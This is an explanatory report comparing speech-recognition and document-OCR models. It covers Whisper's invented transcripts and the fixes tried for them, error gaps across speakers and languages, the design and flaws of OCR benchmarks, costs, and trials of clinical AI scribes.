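| Deleting repetitions and known invented phrases | 17.1% |
| Voice activity detector (Silero) | 8.0% |
| Detector and deletion together | 6.5% |

Without a remedy, there were more errors than spoken words. The detector removed most of them, but the test was easy because the speech and the added sound did not overlap. With overlapping sound, the error rate was 10.8 percent. Detectors also mistake noises for speech. Wang and colleagues cite a result in which a later version of the same detector correctly classified only 61 percent of clips in a collection of environmental sounds.

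Filtering a transcript with a list of phrases Whisper is known to invent can also remove real speech, since people do say "thank you". The researchers left such common phrases off their list, so it cannot catch the one Whisper invents most often.

Another approach is to train the model on noise paired with empty transcripts, as Wang and colleagues did with three parts of Whisper's decoder. This training can also make a model miss real speech. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder this way, it stopped transcribing speech altogether. Zolkepli found a milder form of the problem in a Malaysian adaptation of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. The adapted model wrote words for 17 percent of near-silent clips, compared with 62 percent for Whisper's large version. But it recovered only 41 percent of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared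 with 70 percent for Whisper.

Zolkepli addressed this by training on both noise with empty transcripts and synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2 percent of near-silent clips and recovered 83 percent of the spoken phrases. On real recordings without voices, it still wrote words 48 percent of the time, down from nearly 100 percent. The retraining also raised the error rate on English audiobooks from 3.5 to 4.1 percent and the average character error rate across 58 languages from about 31 to 40 percent.

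A third method changes the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its parameters. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with this method, Whisper's large version produced text for 27 percent of non-speech clips, down from 87 percent, with little loss of accuracy on speech.

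None of these methods solves the problem completely, and customers may not get even the basic protections. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, omits several of the safeguards in OpenAI's own Whisper software. Two companies offering "Whisper" could therefore produce quite different transcripts of the same recording.

### From short clips to real recordings

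Even when they don't invent text, recognisers do worse on real recordings than on the short clips that determine most rankings. Srivastav and colleagues reported these English error rates in March 2026.

| System | Short clips | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% |
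| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% |
| Whisper large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

At the higher rates, a transcript of a 9,000-word interview would contain about 660 errors with Scribe v2 and 1,010 with Canary Qwen. On short clips, the two systems had almost the same error rate.

Length isn't the only cause, because the test sets also contain different material. The short clips include audiobooks, which are easy, while the long recordings are earnings calls, TED talks and CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers. Harder material alone would probably have raised every system's error rate by a similar amount, but Scribe v2's rose by 1.5 points and Canary Qwen's by 5.6. Srivastav and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including how each system splits long audio, how much it can process at once and how it handles hesitations. They also suspect that the commercial systems,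 which did best, may have had extra training on similar material.

The setting matters as much as the length. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on up to 1,000 clips from each of several settings. GPT-4o mini checked each transcript against the reference for invented text. These are some of the results for Whisper large v3.

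| Recordings | Word error rate | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |

Speech recognition made about one error in 45 words on audiobooks, but one in five in medical consultations. The medical and court recordings had almost the same error rate, yet invented text was more than three times as common in court. The figures for invented text in the second column are less certain than the error rates in the first. GPT-4o mini's labels matched a human annotator's 60 percent of the time, while two humans agreed 71 percent of the time, and a model judging from text alone can't always distinguish an invention from a severe mishearing.

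### Whose speech it gets wrong

A 2020 study led by Koenecke in the journal *PNAS* tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers.

The technology has changed completely since then, but the gap remained in late 2023. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts collected from six commercial services in October 2023. The error rate was about 5 percentage points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, after adjusting for factors such as age, education, aphasia and background noise. This figure isn't comparable with the 16-point gap in the 2020 study, which used different recordings and a different calculation. It also doesn't describe the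 products on sale in late 2026. Google, for example, has replaced the model they tested.

The same study found that all six services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group. Rev AI did best, with error rates of 12 percent for speakers with aphasia and 6 percent for the control group, and Microsoft did worst, with 17 and 9 percent. Error rates also varied by type of aphasia, from 12 percent for the mildest to 31 percent for the most severe. The best service also depends on the speaker. Whisper ranked third for the mildest type and last for the most severe.

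In the study, five of seven people with aphasia said speech recognition worked "moderately well" for them, and one said "very well". Seven people are too few to generalise from, but the answers make sense because aphasia often makes typing difficult too. A recogniser that gets one word in eight wrong may still be the easiest way for them to write a message.

Accents can produce larger gaps, depending on the model's training. In tests by Atwany and colleagues, Whisper's large v3 and HuBERT, an older recogniser trained on audiobooks, both had error rates of 2.2 percent on audiobooks. On GLOBE, a collection of English in accents from around the world, the rates were 3.4 percent for Whisper and 23.4 percent for HuBERT. A buyer who expects to record accented speech should ask for results on it, because the audiobook scores did not show this difference.

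Differences between languages are larger still. In Srivastav and colleagues' tests of German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, Scribe v2's error rate stayed between 2.3 and 3.3 percent. Zolkepli tested Whisper large v3 on 58 languages, with 20 clips in each, and measured wrong characters instead of wrong words because some languages don't put spaces between words. The character error rate was about 1 percent for Spanish, Italian and Dutch. For Somali, Khmer and Amharic it was between 144 and 181 percent, meaning there were more errors than characters in the reference. A language's presence on Whisper's list of 99 therefore doesn't mean that its transcripts are usable.

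Parakeet TDT v3 and Canary 1B v2 are more accurate than Whisper in English, but each covers only 25 languages, nearly all of them European. Meta's Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages, but its error rate in English is slightly higher than Whisper's.

### Errors that read well

The harm from an error depends partly on whether anyone notices it. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which most readers will recognise as "orchestra violins". A phrase that repeats 20 times is also hard to miss. "Hyperactivated antibiotics", a drug that Whisper invented, is more dangerous because it appears in a grammatical sentence about an illness. People who are deaf or hard of hearing and rely on captions are especially at risk because they can't compare the text with the sound.

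Invented text is also often hard for software to detect. In *HALAS*, Barański and colleagues used a small language model to measure how natural each transcript was. This measure scored at most 0.62 at separating transcripts with invented text from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the invented text was in transcripts with a word error rate of only about 6 percent, so even a mostly accurate transcript can contain invented text.

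Many transcription services offer confidence scores to help editors check transcripts. Each word usually gets a score between 0 and 1, based on the probability the model gave that word. If the scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten words with a score of 0.9 will be right, and an editor can concentrate on low-scoring words.

Confidence scores should work better for catching misheard words than invented ones. A recogniser that cannot tell "fifteen" from "fifty" will split the probability between them, so whichever it outputs gets a low score. But a next-word decoder that has already written "thanks for" may give "watching" a high probability even if the recording is silent.

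OpenAI had a related problem with Whisper, which also estimates the probability that a stretch of audio contains no speech. Radford and colleagues found that this estimate was not enough on its own, so OpenAI's software treats a stretch as silent only if the estimate is high and the average probability of the transcribed words is low. Invented text can still get through if the model assigns it a high probability.

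Researchers have looked for better warning signs of invented text inside the recogniser. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports that several layers of Whisper's decoder carry such signals. The best detector in *HALAS* uses three of these layers. It caught 59 percent of the clips in which Whisper's large v3 had invented text, and 54 percent of its warnings were correct. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, even though they were given the correct transcript. Both are old models, and a current one might do better.

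Even that detector would be frustrating to use. Its results imply that it raises a false alarm on about 9 percent of clips without invented text. If one clip in a hundred contained invented text, an editor who checked every warning would listen to about 16 clips for each real case found, and would still miss four cases in ten. The false-alarm rate may be lower on clearer recordings, since *HALAS* consists of difficult ones. If someone has kept the audio, listening again to a quotation or a dose is safer than assuming it is correct because the detector gave no warning.

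## Specialised document OCR compared with general vision models

Several general models read documents at least as accurately as specialised OCR models, whereas the best dedicated speech models keep a small lead over general ones. The main advantage of specialised OCR models is their lower price. Accuracy is harder to measure for a page than for a transcript, because a page can contain tables and formulas as well as text, and the order of its parts matters.

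### Three ways to read a page

Suppose an accountant wants to extract the contents of a scanned annual report. One page has a heading, two columns of text, a table of revenue by region and a footnote. A document reader usually returns the page as markup, which is text with codes that show its structure. Markdown is common for headings and paragraphs, HTML for tables and LaTeX for formulas.

A multi-stage reader analyses the layout first. It draws a box around each region, labels it as a heading, text, table or footnote, and works out the order in which a person would read the boxes. It then cuts out each region, transcribes it separately, with columns as text and tables as HTML, and joins the results. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a large comparison of document readers, describes two versions of this design. PaddleOCR-VL and GLM-OCR use one model to find the regions and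 another to read them. MinerU2.5 uses a single model for both jobs, first on the whole page and then on each region.

Cutting up the page lets the model read small print in more detail and transcribe only one region at a time. But if it fails to draw a box around a footnote, the footnote is missing from the output. The design also takes more work to set up. According to *OCR*, a list of document models on Hugging Face last reviewed in September 2026, GLM-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 can only read whole pages with their developers' own software.

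An end-to-end reader converts a page image to markup without a separate layout step. An encoder turns the image into vectors, and a decoder writes the markup from top to bottom, one token at a time, much like a speech recogniser with a language-model decoder. The model has to learn from its training examples that the left column comes before the right. Cohere's Parse 5, released in August 2026, works this way. *Cohere Parse 5 loses the benchmark on points* (Kerner, 2026) describes it as a 2.3-billion-parameter model that takes one page at a time and returns Markdown, with tables in HTML. An end-to-end reader can use the whole page as context, but it can also skip or repeat a paragraph, and a very dense page may exceed its output limit.

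The third option is to give the page to a general vision-language model with a prompt such as "transcribe this page as Markdown, with tables in HTML". *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) describes a typical vision-language model as an image encoder, a language model and a connector between them. Most end-to-end specialists have the same parts, but they differ from general models in training and size. Most specialists have between 0.1 and 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.6, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion, of which it uses 32 billion at a time. A general model can also answer a question about the revenue table without transcribing it.

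As with speech, some products fall between specialist and general models. The specialist dots.mocr, which has three billion parameters, can also generate graphics, so the *OCR* list advises users to pick its transcription prompt.

### Turning a page into a score

*OmniDocBench* (2024) introduced the test that most developers quote. The first version had 981 pages of nine types, such as academic papers, slides, financial reports and exam papers. Annotators drew a box around every element and recorded its correct text, table code or formula. The version developers used in 2026 has 1,651 pages and scores text, tables and formulas in different ways.

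Text is scored by edit distance, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the longer text. A score of zero is perfect. On a shipping document in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, GLM-OCR transcribed a total of $426,370.00 as $420,370.00. On a page of 2,000 characters, that one wrong character would add only 0.0005 to the edit distance.

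Tree edit distance similarity (TEDS) is the measure for tables. HTML describes a table as a tree that branches into rows, which branch into cells. The software counts the changes needed to turn the system's tree into the correct one, divides by the number of parts in the larger tree and subtracts the result from 1. A table with five rows of three cells has 21 parts (the table itself, five rows and 15 cells). A system that leaves out one row misses four parts and scores 1 − 4/21, or 0.81.

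Formulas need another method because different LaTeX code can produce the same formula. For example, x^2 and x^{2} look identical in print. Character detection matching (CDM) turns both formulas into images and checks whether the same characters appear in the same places.

*P2TPO* (2026), a paper on training document readers, gives the formula that combines the three:

Overall = 100 ÷ 3 × [(1 − text edit distance) + CDM + TEDS]

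For example, a system with a text edit distance of 0.08, a CDM of 0.85 and a TEDS of 0.90 would have an overall score of 100 × ((1 − 0.08) + 0.85 + 0.90) ÷ 3, or 89.0.

Formulas make up a third of this total, even if a customer's documents rarely contain them. Raising the reader's formula score (CDM) from 0.85 to 0.97 would add 4 points to the overall score, while removing every text error would add only 2.7, although the accountant would much prefer the second improvement. Reading order is scored separately and doesn't count towards the total.

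olmOCR-bench, from the Allen Institute for AI, replaces these measures with 7,010 pass-or-fail checks on 1,403 pages. A check on the annual report might ask whether the footnote appears, whether the left column comes before the right, or whether the figure for Asia is in the same row as the word "Asia". This avoids penalising harmless differences in formatting. But there are only about five checks per page, so most wrong digits would cost nothing. ParseBench, a newer test of business documents, has 169,011 rules for 2,078 pages, or about 81 per page. They cover text, tables, charts, formatting and whether the reader can show where on the page each item came from.

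### Errors in the standard test

Scores on OmniDocBench have become too high to tell the leaders apart. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's developers report 96.33. In May 2026, an earlier version of *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reported an audit of the reference answers in OmniDocBench's 1,355-page edition. The researchers screened all 21,353 blocks that count towards the score and confirmed 2,580 errors, a rate of 12.08 percent. These included missing words, extra words, invented text and tables with the wrong structure.

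The audit counted a block as an error if it had even one stray word, so its 12 percent figure is not the share of characters that are wrong. But the top models were only 1 or 2 points apart, so the mistakes could easily have decided their order, as the faulty VoxPopuli references may have done for speech recognisers. The pages have also been public since late 2024, so the developers of more than 20 later models could have trained on them.

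### Clean pages and photographs

The same researchers built a replacement called PureDocBench. They had language models write 1,475 pages in web code, including invoices, medical records, contracts and logistics documents, and a browser rendered the pages as images. The reference answers came from the same code, so nobody had to transcribe them from the images, and people then checked them in several rounds.

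Each page has three versions. The first is clean. In the second, software imitates damage such as fax noise, ink bleeding through the paper or uneven lighting. For the third, the researchers used a phone to photograph a printout, a photocopy or a monitor, or passed a screenshot through the compression that social media apps use. The correct answer is the same for all three, so any difference between a model's scores comes from the image.

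The current version of the study covers 58 models. GLM-5.3-Flash, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the highest average, at 79.69. TeleOCR, a specialised multi-stage OCR system, has 78.55. The highest average has risen by more than 5 points since May, when it was 74.11 and the study covered 40 models.

The averages hide a much larger difference between clean and captured pages.

| Model | Type | Clean | Captured | Drop |
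|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | Specialist, multi-stage | 87.16 | 69.08 | 18.08 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General | 79.97 | 75.73 | 4.24 |
| FD-RL | Specialist, end-to-end | 78.38 | 67.04 | 11.34 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | General | 76.14 | 69.85 | 6.29 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialist, multi-stage | 75.87 | 62.56 | 13.31 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 73.45 | 63.47 | 9.98 |

TeleOCR scores 7 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on clean pages and almost 7 points lower on captured ones. On a mixture of the two, TeleOCR would score higher if more than about 48 percent of the pages were clean. TeleOCR is therefore the better choice for an accountant who downloads reports as PDFs, while Gemini 3.6 Flash is better for one whose clients send phone photos of receipts.

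The pattern holds beyond these six models. In the May version, the researchers averaged six strong models of each type. On captured pages, the general models lost 8.52 points and the multi-stage specialists lost 14.21. With simulated damage, the losses were 0.99 and 4.90. This is probably because general models learn from huge numbers of ordinary photographs, while many specialists learn mainly from neat scans and PDFs. Multi-stage specialists also depend on drawing their boxes correctly, which is harder when a page is creased or photographed at an angle.

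Some of the captured images were too poor to read. Two annotators checked the most likely cases and found 83, mostly very long pages that had lost their fine print when photographed. Leaving these out raised scores on the captured images by an average of 2.32 points, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking and the top ten stayed the same.

### What size buys

MinerU2.5-Pro has 1.2 billion parameters and averages 70.07 over the three versions, and Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, does no better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate general model on the speech list, scored about the same in the May version. Larger models don't reliably score higher within one family either. The 397-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's general model Qwen3.5 averaged 66.72, while the four-billion-parameter version averaged 69.82, mostly because it was better at tables.

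The average scores for each kind of content show where general models do better. The overall scores below for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are calculated using the formula given earlier.

| Model | Type | Text | Formulas | Tables | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 72.1 | 73.5 | 85.5 | 77.0 |
| FD-RL | Specialist | 76.5 | 64.7 | 80.5 | 73.9 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialist | 71.0 | 59.9 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
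| Kimi K2.6 | General | 68.0 | 64.7 | 77.6 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 59.8 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 5 leads FD-RL by 3 points overall, but FD-RL, which has only four billion parameters, is better at plain text. Without formulas, Claude Opus 5 would average 78.8 and FD-RL 78.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol would fall further behind, to 68.8. For the accountant, the best general model in this table therefore has almost no lead over a specialist that could run on a single graphics card.

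PureDocBench also casts doubt on whether buyers can rely on some of the scores that developers report. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scores 96.33 on OmniDocBench but averages 59.33 on PureDocBench, below the 66.7 of its predecessor, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. The developers may have tuned the newer version too closely to OmniDocBench, or the researchers may have run it incorrectly.

PureDocBench has its own weaknesses. Language models wrote its pages, so the wording may be unusually easy for other language models to guess. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark contains little handwriting and few pages that resemble old books. It also keeps OmniDocBench's scoring method, so formulas still count for a third of the overall score.

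Specialists may do better on the material that PureDocBench leaves out. *Churro* (2025) presents a three-billion-parameter model for reading historical documents, trained on a collection of 99,491 pages spanning 22 centuries and 46 language groups. On test pages from the collection, its output was 82.3 percent similar to the reference for print and 70.1 percent for handwriting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models, was 1.4 points behind on print and 6.5 on handwriting. Churro had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same sources, and Google has since released several newer models. Still, special training probably helps most with handwriting, because the internet has far less transcribed handwriting than print.

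### What a page costs

Cohere markets Parse 5 on its price of $1.50 per 1,000 pages and admits that larger general models are more accurate. Kerner reports scores from Cohere's own comparison on ParseBench.

| Model or service | Type | ParseBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | General | 81.8 |
| Cohere Parse 5 | Specialist | 79.2 |
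| LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | Specialist | 78.3 |
| Mistral OCR 4 | Specialist | 74.5 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | Specialist | 69.3 |

The scores cover text, tables and formatting. Cohere left out ParseBench's two other categories, layout and charts, because Parse 5 doesn't return the position of each piece of text and describes charts instead of extracting their data. Nils Reimers, a vice president at Cohere, defends describing charts by saying that extraction can lose details such as a line's colour. Customers who need the numbers behind a chart will have to use another tool.

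Cohere, which sells Parse 5, also estimated that it would be more than 98 percent cheaper than GPT-5.5 for one hypothetical financial company that processes 750 million documents a year. If Cohere used the list price for Parse 5, the estimate implies that GPT-5.5 costs more than $75 per 1,000 pages.

On those figures, the accountant would pay about $73.50 more to have GPT-5.5 read 1,000 pages. If checking and correcting the output costs $30 an hour, $73.50 covers almost two and a half hours of work, or about nine seconds a page. GPT-5.5 is worth the extra cost if it saves more time than that. The choice between MAI-Transcribe-2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for speech was easier because the cheaper product also made fewer errors.

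Running a model on rented hardware can cost much less. Daniel van Strien, who works at Hugging Face, compared the cost of eight downloadable models in November 2026. According to IT之家's *AI模型大幅降低古籍数字化成本* (2026), a Chinese news report, he used 850 pages from old natural history books, the 1771 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and typed or printed archive documents. He ran every model on the same type of graphics processor, rented for $2.75 an hour.

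With images of the same size, the oldest model, RolmOCR (April 2025), cost about $0.51 per 1,000 pages, and the newest, LightOnOCR-3-0.8B (October 2026), cost less than $0.10. At that rental price, these costs correspond to about 11 minutes per 1,000 pages for RolmOCR and about two for LightOnOCR. LightOnOCR was at least as accurate as RolmOCR on book pages.

Van Strien found that running a model more efficiently could save as much money as replacing an old model, or more. Ways to do this included using smaller images, newer software or a faster processor, and spreading the pages more evenly. Two libraries using the same model could therefore pay very different amounts.

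An archive could read a million pages with LightOnOCR for $65 to $130 in rental fees, depending on the material. Parse 5 would cost $1,500 at its list price, and GPT-5.5 more than $75,000 by Cohere's estimate. The rental fees don't include wages for setting up the model and dealing with failed pages, which for a small archive could easily exceed the $1,500 price of Parse 5.

General models also differ a lot in price. The November 2026 version of *OCR Benchmark*, from the computer-vision toolmaker Roboflow, includes the latest releases. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, with 89.7 percent at a high reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 89.0 percent at the same setting, for about a tenth of the cost and in about a seventh of the time. Cohere's comparison included neither model, so the 98 percent saving may already be out of date.

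### Votes, tilted pages and other rankings

The website OCR Arena ranks models by visitors' votes instead of reference answers. Visitors compare the outputs of two unnamed models for the same page and vote for the better one. In these blind votes, general models have beaten specialist models that lead the benchmarks.

One explanation is that visitors bring more varied documents than the benchmarks contain, including the kind of photographs on which general models do best. Dasanaike, who built a private test from documents that social scientists use, similarly complains that OmniDocBench has too many clean, modern, printed pages and too few handwritten census records and damaged forms. Another possible explanation is that voters notice an untidy table at once but probably don't compare every number with the original, so a neat output with a wrong digit can win.

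Rankings of commercial document readers are also sensitive to small changes in the pages. For *Introducing BenchBench*, Reducto, which sells one of these products, tested eight of them on 12 public benchmarks, using up to 500 pages from each. It then tilted the pages by 2 to 4 degrees, about as much as in a careless photocopy, and repeated the tests. The typical score fell by only 2.2 percent, but first place changed on 6 of the 12 benchmarks. On 9 of the 12, the original gap between first and second place was smaller than the typical loss from tilting.

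Reducto tested no general models on their own, so the experiment can't show whether they handle tilted pages better, although the PureDocBench results suggest that they would. It does show that a small lead on straight pages is weak evidence of which product will do best on an office's real scans.

Strict scoring rules caused some of the instability. In one example, a system preserved every number in a table of statistics but put each standard error in the same cell as its coefficient, while the reference put standard errors in separate rows. The benchmark gave it zero, the same score as a system that missed the whole table. A person might not mind the difference, but a program expecting separate rows could fail.

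Reducto prefers to have a language model look at the page and judge the outputs without seeing the companies' names. With this judge, tilting changed first place on only 2 of the 12 benchmarks. In a separate study, the judge agreed with human reviewers 84 percent of the time when both picked a winner.

Reducto itself points out some of the reasons to be wary of the judge. Reducto wrote the judge, and its own product wins most of the comparisons. When Reducto replaced the underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, the winner stayed the same in all 24 cases, but with Gemini 4 Argon it stayed the same in only 15. Reducto has published the outputs, prompts and verdicts, so buyers can repeat the judging with another model.

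### Invented text on blank pages

Like Whisper, document-reading models can invent text when the input gives the decoder little information. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) describes an extreme case in which OvisOCR2, a specialist model, received a blank page from an 1881 Russian insect journal. It wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times and stopped only when it reached its output limit.

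Three other models, given a blank page, wrote the same sentence once. They may have learned the sentence from similar artificial training pages, since people often use it to display fonts. Of the 26 models that van Strien examined, 19 got stuck in a loop on at least one of 2,165 pages from old natural history books, and the worst did so on more than 6 percent of them, or at least 130 pages.

A single loop can distort a model's score. OvisOCR2 repeated an invented 44-character sentence on one blank page, adding about 65,000 characters. If a full page has 2,000 characters, that equals misreading every character on 33 pages. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which uses the same 2,165 pages, therefore reports errors on nearly empty pages separately. Models that read ordinary pages well can still do badly on nearly empty ones.

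Repetition loops are easy to find. Van Strien suggests looking for several outputs in a batch that have exactly the same maximum length, checking whether an output has reached the model's token limit, or compressing the last few hundred characters to see whether they repeat. OpenAI's Whisper software uses a similar compression test. The length checks can raise false alarms, because a long page can reach the limit without any repetition.

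A multi-stage reader should be less likely to invent text on blank pages, since its layout step should find no regions to transcribe. That step could still mistake a stain or the shadow of the binding for text, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Wrong numbers and silent corrections

Changed numbers are more dangerous than loops because they look normal. PureDocBench has many examples from both specialist and general models. On a hotel dashboard with uneven lighting, Gemini 3.1 Pro read revenue growth of 11 percent as 112 percent. HunyuanOCR dropped the $3,845.00 total from a table in a medical bill. On a distorted image of a supplier's price quotation, another model gave the payment tied to hardware delivery as 20 percent instead of 40 percent.

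In the hotel and price quotation examples, the same model read the clean version of the page correctly, so the damage to the image must have caused the errors. The output doesn't show that the model was any less sure of these figures. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate kinds of failure, and the study doesn't give a rate for errors like these.

A model can also replace an unusual word with a more common one, even when the page is legible. This makes ordinary documents easier to read, but it is a problem for a lawyer who needs the exact wording of a badly typed contract, or a teacher who wants to see a pupil's spelling mistakes.

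*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tests whether models silently correct text by changing about 5 percent of the characters in documents and giving models images of the altered text. An accurate transcription should reproduce the mistakes. The paper concludes that the knowledge of language that helps these models read well may also lead them to rewrite imperfect text silently. It adds that OmniDocBench and similar tests were not designed to detect such corrections. Few of their pages contain deliberate mistakes, so a model that corrects everything will rarely lose points and may gain some when a word is blurred.

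Old documents make the problem worse, because their spelling is unfamiliar and the print is often damaged. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, argues that models may score well on modern pages partly because they can guess the wording. On a page too faded to read, guessing leads to errors. A low character error rate can hide these errors, since an invented name is only a few characters long. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026), a study of eighteenth-century English books, likewise warns that overall error rates give scholars little idea of how far they can rely on a text.

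Whether a change to the printed text counts as an error depends on the user. Many old books use the long s (ſ), as in "Philoſophiæ". The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* scores each page twice, once requiring the long s and once accepting a modern one. A library that wants people to find the word "philosophy" can use the lenient score, while a historian of printing needs the strict one.

Specialised OCR models can also silently correct text, because most of them contain a language model. A small language model that processes only a cropped region has less context to draw on, so it might correct less, but the studies described here don't establish that.

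Some wrong numbers contradict other information on the page. When GLM-OCR misread the total on the shipping document, it correctly transcribed the same amount written out in words, so a program that compared the two would have caught the mistake. A program could also check that the rows of the accountant's revenue table add up to its total. Someone has to compare figures that can't be checked this way with the scan, which takes a few seconds for a single number.

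## Who uses transcription and OCR tools, and what trials of them found

Benchmarks compare tools on the same files, but they don't show how many people use the tools or whether the tools save work. Surveys of "AI use" often don't separate transcribing interviews from other uses, such as drafting articles with a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, published in November 2025, reports how often 1,004 UK journalists said they used AI for each of 31 tasks. The table gives the results for five of those tasks.

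| Task | Use AI at least monthly | Use AI daily |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription or captioning | 49% | 8% |
| Translation | 33% | 5% |
| Grammar checking or copy-editing | 30% | 14% |
| Story research | 22% | 4% |
| Writing parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% | 4% |

Only 10 percent of the journalists used AI at least monthly to write first drafts, about a fifth of the share who used it for transcription. Grammar checking was the most common daily use, probably because journalists edit text every day but record interviews less often.

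The researchers collected the answers between August and November 2024, so drafting and research may have caught up since. The survey also doesn't separate dedicated tools from general ones, so a journalist who uploaded a recording to ChatGPT counts as using AI for transcription, just like one who paid for a specialised service.

Before showing the list of tasks, the researchers asked journalists how often they worked with AI in general. Journalists reported less use in response to this question than on the list, which the researchers think jogged their memories. The difference seems to be large. Based on the task list, 56 percent of journalists used AI at least weekly, but the report's breakdown by gender, presumably based on the general question, puts weekly use at 36 percent for men and 30 percent for women. A general question could easily miss people who don't think of transcription software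 as AI.

Business surveys are less precise about documents. *Lessons From the Leading Edge* (Adrian and Rogers, 2025) reports that 51 percent of about 400 organisations had document analysis in production, compared with 23 percent in the previous year's survey. In the 2025 study, 36 percent had content creation in production and 33 percent had chatbots. Adrian and Rogers work for the analyst firm BARC, and Bigeye, which sells software for monitoring company data, sponsored the study.

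Document analysis covers much more than OCR. It would include using a chat model to summarise contracts that were already digital text. Some of the document analysis probably ran on general models, since 72 percent of the organisations listed OpenAI's GPT models as part of their AI strategy.

*AI-driven document processing projects rise as paper persists* (Williams, 2025) reports a survey of 600 large American and European enterprises, 65 percent of which were considering or implementing projects to process documents with AI. Many of the projects would replace an older system, so some of these companies had been processing documents automatically for years.

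Official statistics can miss transcription and OCR altogether. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, found that 18 percent of businesses with at least ten employees used large language models in June 2026, and 6 percent used machine learning to process images. Because these categories describe technologies rather than tasks, a firm that scans every invoice might tick either box, depending on which technology its software uses and whether anyone at the firm knows.

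### Trials of clinical note-taking tools

The best evidence on benefits comes from medicine, in randomised trials of ambient AI scribes. These tools record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor checks and edits. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes one scribe, Note Buddy, used at Singapore General Hospital. Speech recognition produces a transcript that identifies the speaker and language of each word, and then OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model, condenses the transcript into a note.

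The trials therefore measure speech recognition and a general language model together, so their results do not isolate transcription. If an allergy is missing from a note, either part could have caused the omission. A mediocre transcript can also produce a good note, because most of what people say in a consultation is left out of the note.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025, and the record software logged how long each physician spent on each note.

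Nabla reduced the time per note by 9.5 percent compared with the control group, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 17.2 percent. DAX reduced it by 1.7 percent, which could easily be chance. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time for Nabla users fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The average for the control group, which had no scribe, also fell by 18 seconds, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the equivalent saving for DAX at 5 seconds.

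A doctor who writes 20 notes a day and saves 23 seconds on each saves less than eight minutes a day. But the physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits and DAX in 33.5 percent, and the average savings include visits where they didn't use the tools. If all of Nabla's savings came from visits where physicians used it, they would have saved about 78 seconds on each of those notes. Fewer than 10 percent of patients declined the technology, so in most of the visits where physicians didn't use a scribe, they had one available.

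A trial at UW Health in Wisconsin found a larger saving with a scribe from the company Abridge. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 practitioners (48 physicians, 13 physician assistants and 5 nurse practitioners) received the scribe in three waves. The researchers assigned people to waves at random, so those still waiting served as the comparison group.

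Practitioners using the scribe spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. This figure excludes the most extreme 0.5 percent of observations, which the conversion to an eight-hour day had distorted. If a practitioner sees 10 to 15 patients a day, that saves 80 seconds to two minutes per patient. Work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed similar outliers.

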